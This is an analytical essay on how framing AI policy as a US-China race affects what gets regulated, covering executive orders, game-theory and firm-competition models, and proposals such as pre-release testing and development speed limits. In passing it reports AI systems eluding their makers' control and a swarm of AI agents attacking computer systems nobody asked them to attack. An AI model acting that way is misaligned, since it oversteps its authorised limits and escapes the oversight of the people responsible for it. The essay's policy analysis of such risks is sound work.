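# Competitive framing of AI regulation and its effect on what gets regulated

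## What competitive framing is and how its effect can be measured

Competitive framing means presenting a policy mainly as a way to win or keep a lead over rival countries. In artificial intelligence (AI), it usually takes the form of a race, most often between the United States and China. Officials can also present AI as a danger that all countries share, and the US government endorsed both framings within about two years.

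In November 2023, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union presented AI risks as a shared danger at the AI Safety Summit in Britain. Their joint text, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), says many AI risks are "inherently international in nature, and so are best addressed through international cooperation". In December 2025, President Donald Trump used a competitive framing in an order against state AI laws. Near the top, *Executive Order 14365* (2025) says, "To win, United States AI companies must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation."

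Both sentences concern rules for roughly the same companies, but very different measures followed them. The Bletchley signatories went on to safety testing and evaluation of the most capable models. Trump created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened some of their federal broadband money. This comparison can't show whether the language made the difference, by leading officials who think about winning to write subsidies and deregulation and leave out controls on catastrophic risk. The United States had a different president in 2023, and a change of president can alter AI policy whatever words anybody uses.

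### What a frame is

The word "frame" has a fairly precise meaning in political science. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) defines framing as selecting certain parts of a subject and making them "more salient", meaning easier to notice and remember, to promote a particular understanding of the whole. A complete frame includes a problem, its cause, a moral judgment and a remedy. Entman's example was American news during the cold war, in which journalists identified foreign civil wars as problems, blamed communist rebels, condemned them for atheistic aggression and recommended US support for the other side.

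The two AI texts differ on each of these points. In the Bletchley text, the problem is misuse and loss of control of very capable models. The cause is partly that nobody fully understands what those models can do, the judgment is that their developers bear a special responsibility, and the remedy is testing and shared research. In Trump's order, the problem is a patchwork of 50 sets of state rules, state legislatures are to blame, and the remedy is one "minimally burdensome" national standard. The order does not mention catastrophic harm. Entman argued that such omissions can matter as much as what a writer includes, because most people don't think of a problem or remedy that nobody has presented to them.

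Framing also affects which institution decides. In punctuated equilibrium theory, which seeks to explain why policies stay stable for years and then change abruptly, the prevailing way of understanding an issue is its "policy image", and the bodies with authority over it (departments, congressional committees, courts) are its "venues". Advocates who are losing in one venue look for a more sympathetic one, and a new image can help them move the issue there. Leaving AI to trade officials seems natural when it is seen as a commercial product. Presenting it as a weapon gives security agencies a claim to it and makes a rival's progress a matter of national survival, a move scholars call securitization.

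Trump's next major order on AI, *Executive Order 14409* (2026), illustrates the choice of venue. It lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are capable enough at cyberattack to count as "covered frontier models". The Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security lead the design of the scheme for examining those models. The Commerce Department, which houses the government's AI testing centre, has only a consulting role. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service interprets the order as framing AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging attack vector, and presidents typically assign attack vectors to the NSA.

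### Three contests under one word

"Winning" can mean several things, and officials run them together. On the web page for its *AI Action Plan*, a strategy of July 2025, the White House declared: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards". That sentence makes a single victory out of the size of an industry and the spread of its standards. It helps to keep three contests apart:

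- **Building:** having the most capable AI before anybody else does.
- **Selling:** getting other countries to use one's chips, models and technical standards.
- **Lawmaking:** writing the statute that other countries copy. The European Union is the usual example, because of the "Brussels effect", the spread of its rules abroad when firms find it cheaper to follow them everywhere.

These contests call for different policies. A government that wants to build first tries to get power stations and chips quickly and to keep chips from its rivals, while one that wants to sell tries to supply foreigners with plenty of chips from its own firms. The American plan includes both approaches. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an archived copy of the full text, has new export controls on chipmaking equipment a few paragraphs away from a programme to export American hardware, models and standards to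 allies. When the Commerce Department let two Gulf companies, G42 and Humain, buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips, it argued that the sales would promote "continued American AI dominance". Officials give much the same reason for withholding chips from adversaries.

The lawmaking contest is the only one a country can't win by having no law, because other countries need a statute to copy. So competitive language has no built-in tendency toward deregulation, and its effect depends largely on which contest the speaker has in mind.

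### Sorting what a text does

Testing whether a policy's language changes its content requires a description of the content that doesn't depend on the language. Five categories cover most of that content, and the 2025 plan has something in each.

| Kind of provision | What belongs there | Example from the 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic-risk controls | Rules aimed at mass-casualty misuse, severe cyberattack or loss of human control, such as testing, incident reporting and powers to stop a model | A requirement that federally funded research institutions use DNA suppliers that screen orders and customers |
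| Other protective rules | Rules on discrimination, privacy, child safety, fraud, fake media and similar harms | Guidance for agencies on a standard for deepfake evidence |
| Industrial policy | Money, infrastructure, procurement and export promotion for a domestic industry | Federal land for data centres and their power plants |
| Measures to hold back rivals | Export controls and other steps that deny a rival technology or markets | New export controls on components of chipmaking machines |
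| Removal of rules | Repeal, weakening, or preemption (federal law displacing state law) | A review by all agencies to find and repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI |

Lighter rules are also a tool of industrial policy, but they have their own row because much of the dispute is about them.

Each provision should be classified by what it makes people do, regardless of the reason its drafters gave. For example, defenders of export controls on chips often call them a safety measure, and they may be right, but the controls deny chips to a named country, so they belong with the measures to hold back rivals. If the stated reason decided the category, the same language would be counted as both cause and effect, which would guarantee a correlation between the two.

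Agencies with mixed duties need to come apart in the same way. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the government's AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists six duties, and asking whether the centre as a whole is a safety body or a trade body gets nowhere. Taken singly, the duties are manageable:

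- The centre evaluates commercial models for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks. That is a catastrophic-risk control.
- It represents American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. That is removal of rules, pointed abroad.
- It works for "U.S. dominance of international AI standards". That is industrial policy.
- It looks for backdoors in adversaries' AI systems. Here the category depends on what officials do with the findings: a public warning protects buyers, while a ban holds back a rival.

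Research funding is harder to classify. The 2025 plan calls for a programme on interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output) and on methods of controlling AI systems. The main reason it gives is that the military can't rely on systems it doesn't understand. The programme places no duty on any developer, so strictly speaking it is industrial policy, although it might do more for safety than many rules would.

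Each provision needs a separate label for force, meaning whether it binds anyone and whom, because a text can use "shall" often and still require nothing of an AI company. Under the June 2026 order, developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Trump added a clause under which nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing. Elsewhere, the order requires Homeland Security to issue "Binding Operational Directives", but those concern the cyber defence of civilian federal agencies.

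Voluntary provisions are also hard to check. The White House finished the testing framework in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared the following month. An institution can also change while its written mandate stays the same. The testing centre, part of NIST, has a new name, but NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its duties in almost the same words as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". Anyone coding that text would record no change. Yet ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, found that the centre had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials told the reporter that the White House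 had recently asked the staff to report informally to one of its offices.

### Counting the language

Researchers were measuring competitive language about AI well before anyone tried to measure its effect. In 2020, one group reported searching more than 4,000 English-language articles published by Reuters, *Defense One* and *Foreign Affairs* between 2012 and 2019. They looked for any description of AI development as a race between two or more actors, including phrases such as "arms race", "Sputnik moment" and "battle for talent". They sorted each use by whether it was meant to explain the state of the world, motivate a change, or criticise the race idea itself.

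The number of articles with such language grew over the period, but as a share of all AI articles it peaked in 2015. Most uses were explanatory. The Americans who most often used the language to motivate came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department; abroad, they came mainly from the French and Russian governments. These findings are now old, and the three English-language outlets were a narrow sample. The study also did not examine the content of laws. It does establish that race language was common in writing about AI years before the orders of 2025 and 2026. It also shows that anyone counting it has to separate people who use it to press for something from people who are only describing or objecting.

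### What causes what

If race language and deregulation do appear together, the simplest explanation is that the language shapes the content of regulation. The legal scholar Claire Boine takes this view in *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy*, a 2026 law journal essay. Boine argues that American writers and then a congressional commission took up a cold war story about Chinese AI, which made export controls "feel natural and necessary" and cooperation on safety seem naive. Large subsidies for American chip factories followed in 2022. The sequence is plausible, but Boine doesn't test it against rival explanations. An obvious one is that the United States depended on chips from Taiwan, 110 miles from mainland China, as the commission also pointed out. Congress might have paid for the factories for that reason even without the cold war story.

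A third factor may also drive both the framing and the regulation. A new government brings its own vocabulary and policies. Lobbyists who want fewer rules can supply both the draft and the argument for it. The technology can also produce a shock. In September 2026, after reports of AI systems eluding their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, ABC News reported. The White House was still talking about American leadership in November, so the content of policy had moved somewhat toward safety while the language had stayed the same.

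Alternatively, competitive language may only justify a decision that officials have already made. Entman called the frame in a news text "the imprint of power", a record of who won the fight over it, and the same may be true of official texts. Trump's order against state AI laws gives this reading some support. Of his three complaints about those laws, one is that companies must comply with 50 regimes, a burden that could slow a country in a race. The other two, that states force ideological bias into models and that they regulate beyond their borders, don't depend on competition with China.

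Several kinds of evidence can separate these explanations:

- **Timing.** If officials or lobbyists had drafted a measure before anyone attached the race to it, the language did not produce it. Earlier drafts, failed bills and lobbying letters are the places to look.
- **Cases where only one thing moves.** Trump used the phrase "global AI dominance" in both the December 2025 and the June 2026 orders, yet the earlier one is mostly an attack on state rules and the later one offers pre-release testing. Something other than the phrase must account for that. The mismatch occurs the other way round too: at Bletchley the signatories warned of "catastrophic" harm and bound nobody to anything.
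- **Experiments.** Entman recounts the best-known one, by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the certain option was "200 people will be saved", 72 percent chose it. When the same option read "400 people will die", 22 percent did. So wording alone can reverse a majority. But the subjects had one description in front of them and no stake in the answer, whereas legislators hear from staff, lobbyists and opponents, all with frames of their own.

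The most convincing evidence would be a provision whose design makes sense only if its drafters believed the competitive story. Boine gives an example that doesn't involve competition. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. That threshold makes sense only to someone who believes that danger grows with computing power, and Boine traces it to the AI safety researchers who believed this and proposed the measure. The competitive equivalent would be a rule that makes no sense without a rival, such as a testing period whose length depends on how far behind the other country is.

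## The view that race language displaces catastrophic-risk controls

Many critics of competitive framing think it harms controls on catastrophic risk most. They argue that officials who see AI as a contest with China come to regard testing, incident reporting and powers to stop a model as handicaps, so they weaken such rules or never write them.

The Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) made an early version of the argument in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They treated talk of a race and an actual race as separate dangers, and warned that both could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance or make conflict more likely. They thought the talk had some basis, since research groups were already competing for a small pool of talent and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. But they thought describing the rush to build AI differently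 might encourage collaboration.

Ó hÉigeartaigh took a harder line in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). The fiction is that the United States and China are racing for a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so great that the loser could never recover. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of his co-authors, adds that the story could become self-fulfilling. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a longer statement of the same position, which starts by saying that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. According to that statement, the stronger versions of the race story come almost entirely from the West. The companies actually racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work, are mostly American and are racing one another.

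China's published plans give some support to the claim that it isn't racing to build AGI. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI, and that Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralise the computing power a state-led AGI project would need. But several heads of Chinese AI companies have said they want to build AGI, and governments don't publish all their plans. Whether China is racing matters because, if it is, American officials who drop a safety rule may be responding to China's actions rather than to race language.

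In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri (2025) makes a case that doesn't depend on whether the race is real. Abiri describes a belief called the "Regulation Sacrifice", that every month of extra speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. The belief assumes that a lead will last, that rules slow companies down a lot, and that a country which gets ahead without safeguards ends up safer overall. Abiri rejects all three assumptions. Against the first, Abiri cites the performance gap between American and Chinese systems, which shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. The title adapts the cold war phrase "mutually assured destruction", because countries that all drop their safeguards expose one another to the same dangerous systems.

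Companies and officials have also used the race argument to justify much more than deregulation. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, found that since the mid-2010s industry had used it mainly to resist rules, including a federal data protection law and a package of antitrust bills in 2022. In what AI Now calls the "AI arms race 2.0", the government added investment, subsidies and export controls, on the grounds that the leading firms' progress was in the national interest. AI Now traces several of these measures to the Biden administration. Its account is good evidence of a turn to industrial policy but weaker evidence about catastrophic-risk controls, because the bills it lists were mostly about privacy, competition and accountability.

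### How the displacement would work

If a country makes its companies test new models for dangerous abilities before release, only those companies are delayed, but everyone, including the rival, benefits from the lower chance of a disaster that could cross borders. So an official who judges policies by their effect on the country's relative position will count the delay and ignore most of the rule's value.

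American officials have reasoned in roughly this way. When Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, his adviser David Sacks said the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", according to Transformer. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying of military AI that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Arbel and Tokson, who are law professors, object that governments normally weigh the benefits of leading an industry against the costs of leaving it unregulated, as they do with drugs and cars, but that officials in a race skip this step and treat deregulation as a necessity. This reasoning also depends on the rival having no comparable rules, and China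 does regulate AI.

Securitization can also move the decision about what to regulate to security agencies. In *Security* (1998), the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described securitization as a process in which a speaker presents something as a threat to the survival of a state or another group. If the audience accepts this, the government can take measures that ordinary politics wouldn't allow. Commerce officials gain influence too, because winning the race also involves selling products, and their departments exist partly to help companies do that.

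This is probably the least certain part of the case. Commerce departments may well dislike rules that slow exporters, but security agencies have no general objection to controls. They are used to testing weapons and stopping people from doing dangerous things, and securitization can justify unusual measures such as a power to halt the training of a model. The move to security agencies may make policy more secretive without weakening it.

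Supporters of subsidies and permits can argue that these measures would help the United States beat China. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". AI Now notes that OpenAI even presented its preferred reading of copyright law, under which companies could train models on other people's work, as a matter of national security. Most controls lack this argument, because it is much harder to explain how a measure such as an incident-reporting rule would help beat China.

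The race argument worked in favour of export controls on chips, even though the controls impose large costs on American companies. AI Now describes Nvidia and Oracle as "deeply unhappy" about losing a huge market. The argument therefore doesn't simply support whatever is cheapest for industry. It supports measures that hurt the rival country or help the home country, even though companies at home can lose money from them. Safety tests are harder to defend on these grounds because they impose costs on American firms but not on Chinese ones.

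Race language also undermines cooperation with the rival. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who in 2024 called the hope of an international safety treaty "fanciful". Transformer reports that Senator Bernie Sanders called for more international cooperation on AI regulation at an event with two Chinese scientists. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. But the following week the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the US and Chinese governments were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent in charge.

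American race language may also affect the debate inside China. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its 2025 plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant said that this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one anecdote, but it shows how talk of a race could help create one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It urges the United States to avoid provoking a race in which both countries cut back on safety practices and the rules about them.

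### Two countries and two games

A simple example shows why officials' beliefs matter so much. Countries A and B both have controls on their most capable models, and each must decide whether to keep them. The scores rank the outcomes for each country from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's score first.

| Outcome | If only the lead matters | If a disaster would hit both |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep controls | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
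| A drops them, B keeps them | 4, 1 | 3, 1 |
| A keeps them, B drops them | 1, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Both drop them | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

If only the lead matters, A should drop its controls whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B keeps its controls, and 2 instead of 1 if B drops them. B is in the same position, so both drop their controls and get 2, though each would have got 3 if both had kept them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify it as the structure behind the usual case for racing, a case they reject.

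Now suppose that carelessness in either country could cause a disaster in both. A's best outcome is now for both countries to keep their controls. Being the only country without controls falls to second, because A's own carelessness might ruin it, and the other two outcomes keep their ranks. If B keeps its controls, A gets 4 by keeping its own and 3 by dropping them, so neither country gains by dropping them first. But if B drops its controls, A still does better to follow (2 instead of 1). It is therefore stable for both countries to keep their controls and also for both to drop them, and the result depends on what each expects the other to do.

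We can calculate how much trust this takes if we treat the scores as amounts instead of rankings. If *p* is the probability that B keeps its controls, A can expect 4*p* + (1 − *p*) from keeping its own controls and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from dropping them. Keeping them is better when *p* is greater than one half. That exact threshold depends on my illustrative numbers, but any game with this ranking has a threshold of this kind.

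Officials never see such a table, so they have to judge which column they are in. Race language can affect their decision in two ways. Officials who hear mainly about the prize for being first, and little about a shared disaster, will tend to think they are in the left-hand column. If they hear that the rival is determined to win, they will think *p* is low, so even officials who fear a disaster may drop the controls.

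*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed model, in which two states choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. In the model, racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The researchers vary how much the winner gains, how far ahead the leader is, how uncertain the technology is and how bad a loss of control would be. If both states think a loss of control would be bad enough, a joint pause becomes stable. If they think it would be even worse, each would pause whatever the other did. The researchers stress that "decisions are not made based on reality, but the players' perception of it". Dung co-wrote this paper and the two others that argue against racing, so the three papers aren't independent opinions.

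In the same model, the temptation to race is strongest when the two states are almost level, so the narrow gap that Abiri cites as a reason not to race could make officials more eager to race. Abiri could reply that a lead that disappears within months is hardly worth having, and in the model a smaller prize does make a pause easier to sustain.

A more serious objection is that a shared disaster may not deter anyone. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the loss from a catastrophe appears in every player's payoffs and cancels out when they decide how soon to deploy AGI, so its size has no effect on the race. A country that expects its rival to cause the disaster anyway is no safer for holding back. The right-hand column of the table depends on the opposite assumption, that a country's own restraint makes it safer. If that assumption is wrong, officials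 would race even if they talked constantly about the shared danger.

### Competition among firms

Fatalism of this kind also appears in a model of competing companies. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, assume that firms see enormous value in reaching AGI first and that an unsafe AGI could cause an existential catastrophe. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI.

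As more firms join the race, each devotes a larger share of its resources to speed and a smaller share to safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. A catastrophe would also affect firms that stayed out, so they "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins", Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the economists work.

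Each of these policies helps only in some circumstances, so the results don't make a simple case for more regulation or less. Reducing the number of firms can help. Restricting computing power can backfire when there are few firms, because each could have used the extra computing power for safety as well as speed. When there are many firms, extra computing power makes a catastrophe more likely. If one firm can credibly commit to going slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and a cautious public AGI project can have a similar effect.

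Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model competition among firms. They do not test the effect of words, and their result about the number of firms doesn't carry over easily to a contest between two governments. Language might still matter, for example by changing how large the prize for arriving first appears. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) credits a 2016 paper by Armstrong and colleagues with showing how the value of arriving first can weaken incentives for safety, so officials who exaggerate that value could do harm.

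Race language may also affect safety through the number of firms. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) suggest that competition authorities may have neglected safety because they want to lower barriers to entry and keep up in the global race. If so, the race argument would increase the number of competitors, which reduces safety in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Nobody has measured either effect.

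Choi and colleagues also show that competition doesn't always produce a race to the bottom. In their own model, two firms decide whether to release an AI system immediately or test it first. A strong first-mover advantage can make both release too early. As the probability that the technology is unsafe rises, they can instead become too slow to release, because each hopes to learn from the other's release. At a high enough probability, neither releases early, so enough danger does stop the race, unlike in the model where the catastrophe cancels out. One difference is that an early release in this model makes the firm responsible legally liable, a cost that its competitor doesn't share.

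### A narrower version of the view

Race language might also lead officials to remove some catastrophic-risk controls and keep others. Abiri sorts the dangers of AI by when they are likely to arrive, with cyberattacks and mass disinformation first, biological weapons next and loss of control over AGI last. Abiri thinks deregulation makes all of them worse, but some look more like national security threats than others. A cyberattack or a biological weapon involves an attacker, and security agencies know how to deal with attackers. When a company loses control of its own model, there is no attacker, and the accident happens on the side that is supposed to be winning the race. Officials focused on the race might therefore keep controls on cyber and biological weapons and drop those on loss of control.

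Recent American policy mostly fits this pattern. The government's testing centre evaluates models for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks, and the June 2026 order selects models by their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Hegseth named imperfect alignment as the risk to accept. The 2025 plan did support research on controlling AI systems, but mainly for the military's benefit.

Disbelief in superintelligence or imminent AGI could produce the same pattern without race language. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because nobody has experienced it. Transformer reports that White House adviser Sriram Krishnan has called the belief that AGI is close harmful and all but disproved. An official who agrees with him has little reason to write rules against losing control of AGI, with or without a Chinese rival, whereas hackers and pathogens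 are familiar threats.

The best test of this view would be a government that took both AGI and the race seriously, and the Biden administration comes closest. According to Transformer, key members of the administration grew increasingly concerned about AGI after the release of ChatGPT, and they told reporters that every move was calculated to keep China from reaching AGI first. Yet Biden's executive order required AI companies to report basic safety information to the government, which is hard to reconcile with the broad claim that race thinking displaces catastrophic-risk controls. A narrower version of the claim could still hold if the reporting dealt mainly with weapons and cyberattacks.

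## The view that national leadership is itself the way to safety

Many supporters of the race with China deny that officials have to choose between winning and safety. Their argument has four steps:

1. The country that leads in AI sets the rules for everybody else.
2. China's rules would be worse than America's, or China would have none.
3. Keeping the American lead is therefore a safety measure.
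4. A safety rule that costs the United States its lead defeats its own purpose.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expressed most of this view in his reply to Senator Sanders, when he said that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. If he is right, an official who rejects a testing rule because it would slow American companies may be making the world safer.

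### Whether the leader sets the rules

The claim that the leading country sets the rules conflates building AI, selling it and regulating it. The European Union is well behind in building the most capable models, yet its AI Act applies to American developers who sell there. The United States has most of the leading developers but no federal statute on frontier models for others to copy. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for limits on frontier development in September 2026. Eleven weeks later there were "no new laws, no real enforcement" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

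A lead could still give a country influence in bargaining. Bessent told the Economic Club of New York in June 2026 that China was willing to talk about AI because America was ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). He had said much the same during the Beijing summit in May (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). This is plausible, because a country that is behind has reason to want limits on the leader, but the leader has less reason to accept them. The United States might have to give up part of its lead to get an agreement, but Bessent concluded "so we have to stay ahead". Countries that are roughly equal can also reach agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union first limited their strategic nuclear arsenals in 1972, after the Soviets had largely caught up.

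Whether China's rules would be worse depends on the danger. One of Amodei's fears is that autocratic states will use AI for repression. That is a reason to prefer an American lead even if both countries test their models equally well, but it has little bearing on which country's companies are more likely to lose control of a model. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, wrote that no one in China was having "the same kind of we'd-better-stop moment" as the heads of the American companies. But China does regulate AI, and an American victory wouldn't by itself replace weak rules with strong ones.

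The rest of the argument depends on what a lead is for, which its supporters disagree about. Some treat the lead as a safety margin, meaning time the leader can use to proceed more carefully. Others treat it as market share and want the world to run on American products.

### The lead as a safety margin

Amodei has worked out the safety-margin argument in the most detail, though he began with a different argument. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would build powerful AI quickly and delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use its advantage to gain military superiority and would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. The proposal was mainly meant to help democracies prevail over autocracies and had little to do with gaining time for caution. By January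 2026 he had combined the two aims, arguing in another long essay, summarised by Semafor, that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and a swarm of AI agents in an incident involving OpenAI had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that companies first let outside evaluators work inside them, and that democracies then agree on standards and limits before seeking an agreement with authoritarian governments. He also set a limit on how far democracies could slow down alone. Berkowitz reported his view that if they slowed by more than the American lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead.

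This treats the lead as time that can be used for safety, which changes the last step of the argument. A safety rule defeats its purpose only if it delays the leading country by more than its whole lead. A rule that causes a shorter delay uses the lead as intended.

Suppose the United States is eight months ahead, and each new model has to wait 60 days before it can help build the next one. Over three generations of models, the waits add up to about six months, leaving a lead of two months. If each wait is 90 days, they add up to about nine months and the lead is gone. These figures probably overstate the delay, because people and older models can keep working during the wait. Chinese developers also learn from American models. Revell (2026) reports in *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* that Bessent told Congress they "distill" American models, which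 means training a model on another model's output. If American models improve more slowly, Chinese developers have less to distill.

Amodei thinks "even an extra year or two" of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. By his own reasoning, the United States can't safely take that long if its lead over China is shorter. It would need either a longer lead, which is one purpose of export controls, or an agreement under which China slows down too.

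In November 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five elements. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, describes most of them in detail:

- **Risk assessments.** Developers would assess every frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Outside testing.** Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. The government could block a release or even a training run.
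- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders with access like an employee's would check that safety practices work as the company describes them, much as bank supervisors do.
- **A speed limit.** A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next.
- **Capability thresholds.** An agency would hold back models that become too capable for their safeguards. Amodei had also considered capping the computing power that companies use for research, but he now prefers thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer.

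Parekh thinks the power to block training and the thresholds together amount to "something close to a license to train". These would be very strict catastrophic-risk controls, and Amodei, who proposes them, accepts much of the race story. He writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. So a person can believe in the race and still want strong controls. It is less clear whether a government can, and Congress had not adopted the plan by early December.

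The plan also has to be law for the safety margin to work. Amodei wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." Anthropic's closest competitors are American, so if it waits alone, OpenAI could overtake it while Chinese companies are still months behind. A company can use only its own lead, which may be much smaller than the country's. Anthropic's behaviour is consistent with this. It adopted a 14-day wait, less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei proposes for everyone, and put off training its next model by at least six weeks, as Parekh reported in an earlier instalment.

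### The lead as market share

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, also says that America must win. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he told the Senate Banking Committee in December that the country is best served when "the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". Trump's adviser David Sacks likewise measures victory largely by how much of the world uses American chips and models instead of Chinese ones. Bessent made a related point about adoption in the US Treasury's *Treasury Concludes the Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series* (2026), saying that the countries that deploy AI most effectively "will shape the next era of growth".

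The argument that national leadership makes AI safer depends on rules spreading with products. A foreign government that buys American chips and models gets whatever safeguards their makers built in, and the US government can attach conditions to the sale. But exports spread only the safeguards that exist, so if American companies release models without adequate testing, a larger market share spreads those models more widely.

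Bessent has sometimes gone much further. In June he called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" of AI, and Seth reported that he ranked it above safety and job losses. In September he said that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). Taken literally, the September remark implies that even a safety rule with low compliance costs would be a mistake if it raised the chance of a Chinese victory at all.

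Bessent was less absolute later that month. He proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). He also said that the government would not be a "liability shield" for AI companies (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). Neither position requires an American company to delay a model. He seems willing to accept safety measures that don't threaten the country's lead.

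Bessent and Huang both want American open models, which anyone can download and adapt. Releasing them makes sense as a way to win users from Chinese open models, but it is risky for anyone trying to preserve a safety margin, because Chinese developers can download the models too and the company that released them can't take them back.

### Who should be allowed to buy the chips

The two ideas of a lead imply opposite rules for selling advanced chips to Chinese companies. If the lead is a safety margin, a sale shortens it by giving a competitor computing power to catch up. But a sale extends a lead in market share, because the buyer's engineers write software for American hardware, Nvidia earns money for its next design, and Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei lose a customer. On the second view, an American export ban protects Huawei much as a Chinese import ban would.

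American policy has moved from restricting sales of advanced chips to China towards allowing some. In October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences for certain advanced chips bound for China. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the United States. The following month the Commerce Department issued a rule for reviewing applications to sell the H200 and similar chips case by case, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Trump had said that his talks with the Chinese leader Xi Jinping did not cover Blackwell, Nvidia's most advanced line.

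Selling only older chips fits another of Huang's principles, that America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. How well it works as a compromise also depends on how many chips are sold, because a developer can partly make up for slower chips by buying more of them.

Export controls hold back a rival, but they can also reduce catastrophic risk. They can do this directly by keeping computing power from a developer who would build a dangerous model and release it carelessly, which works even if American companies do nothing differently. They can also do it indirectly by lengthening the American lead so that American companies can slow down, which works only if those companies do slow down. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists chip controls among the measures that safety advocates have pursued. But without a separate domestic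 rule, the controls do not restrict the world's most capable models.

The same controls can protect American model developers by weakening their Chinese competitors, but they reduce Nvidia's sales. Amodei and Huang therefore each recommend the policy that suits his own company. This is a reason to check their arguments, but it doesn't show that either is wrong.

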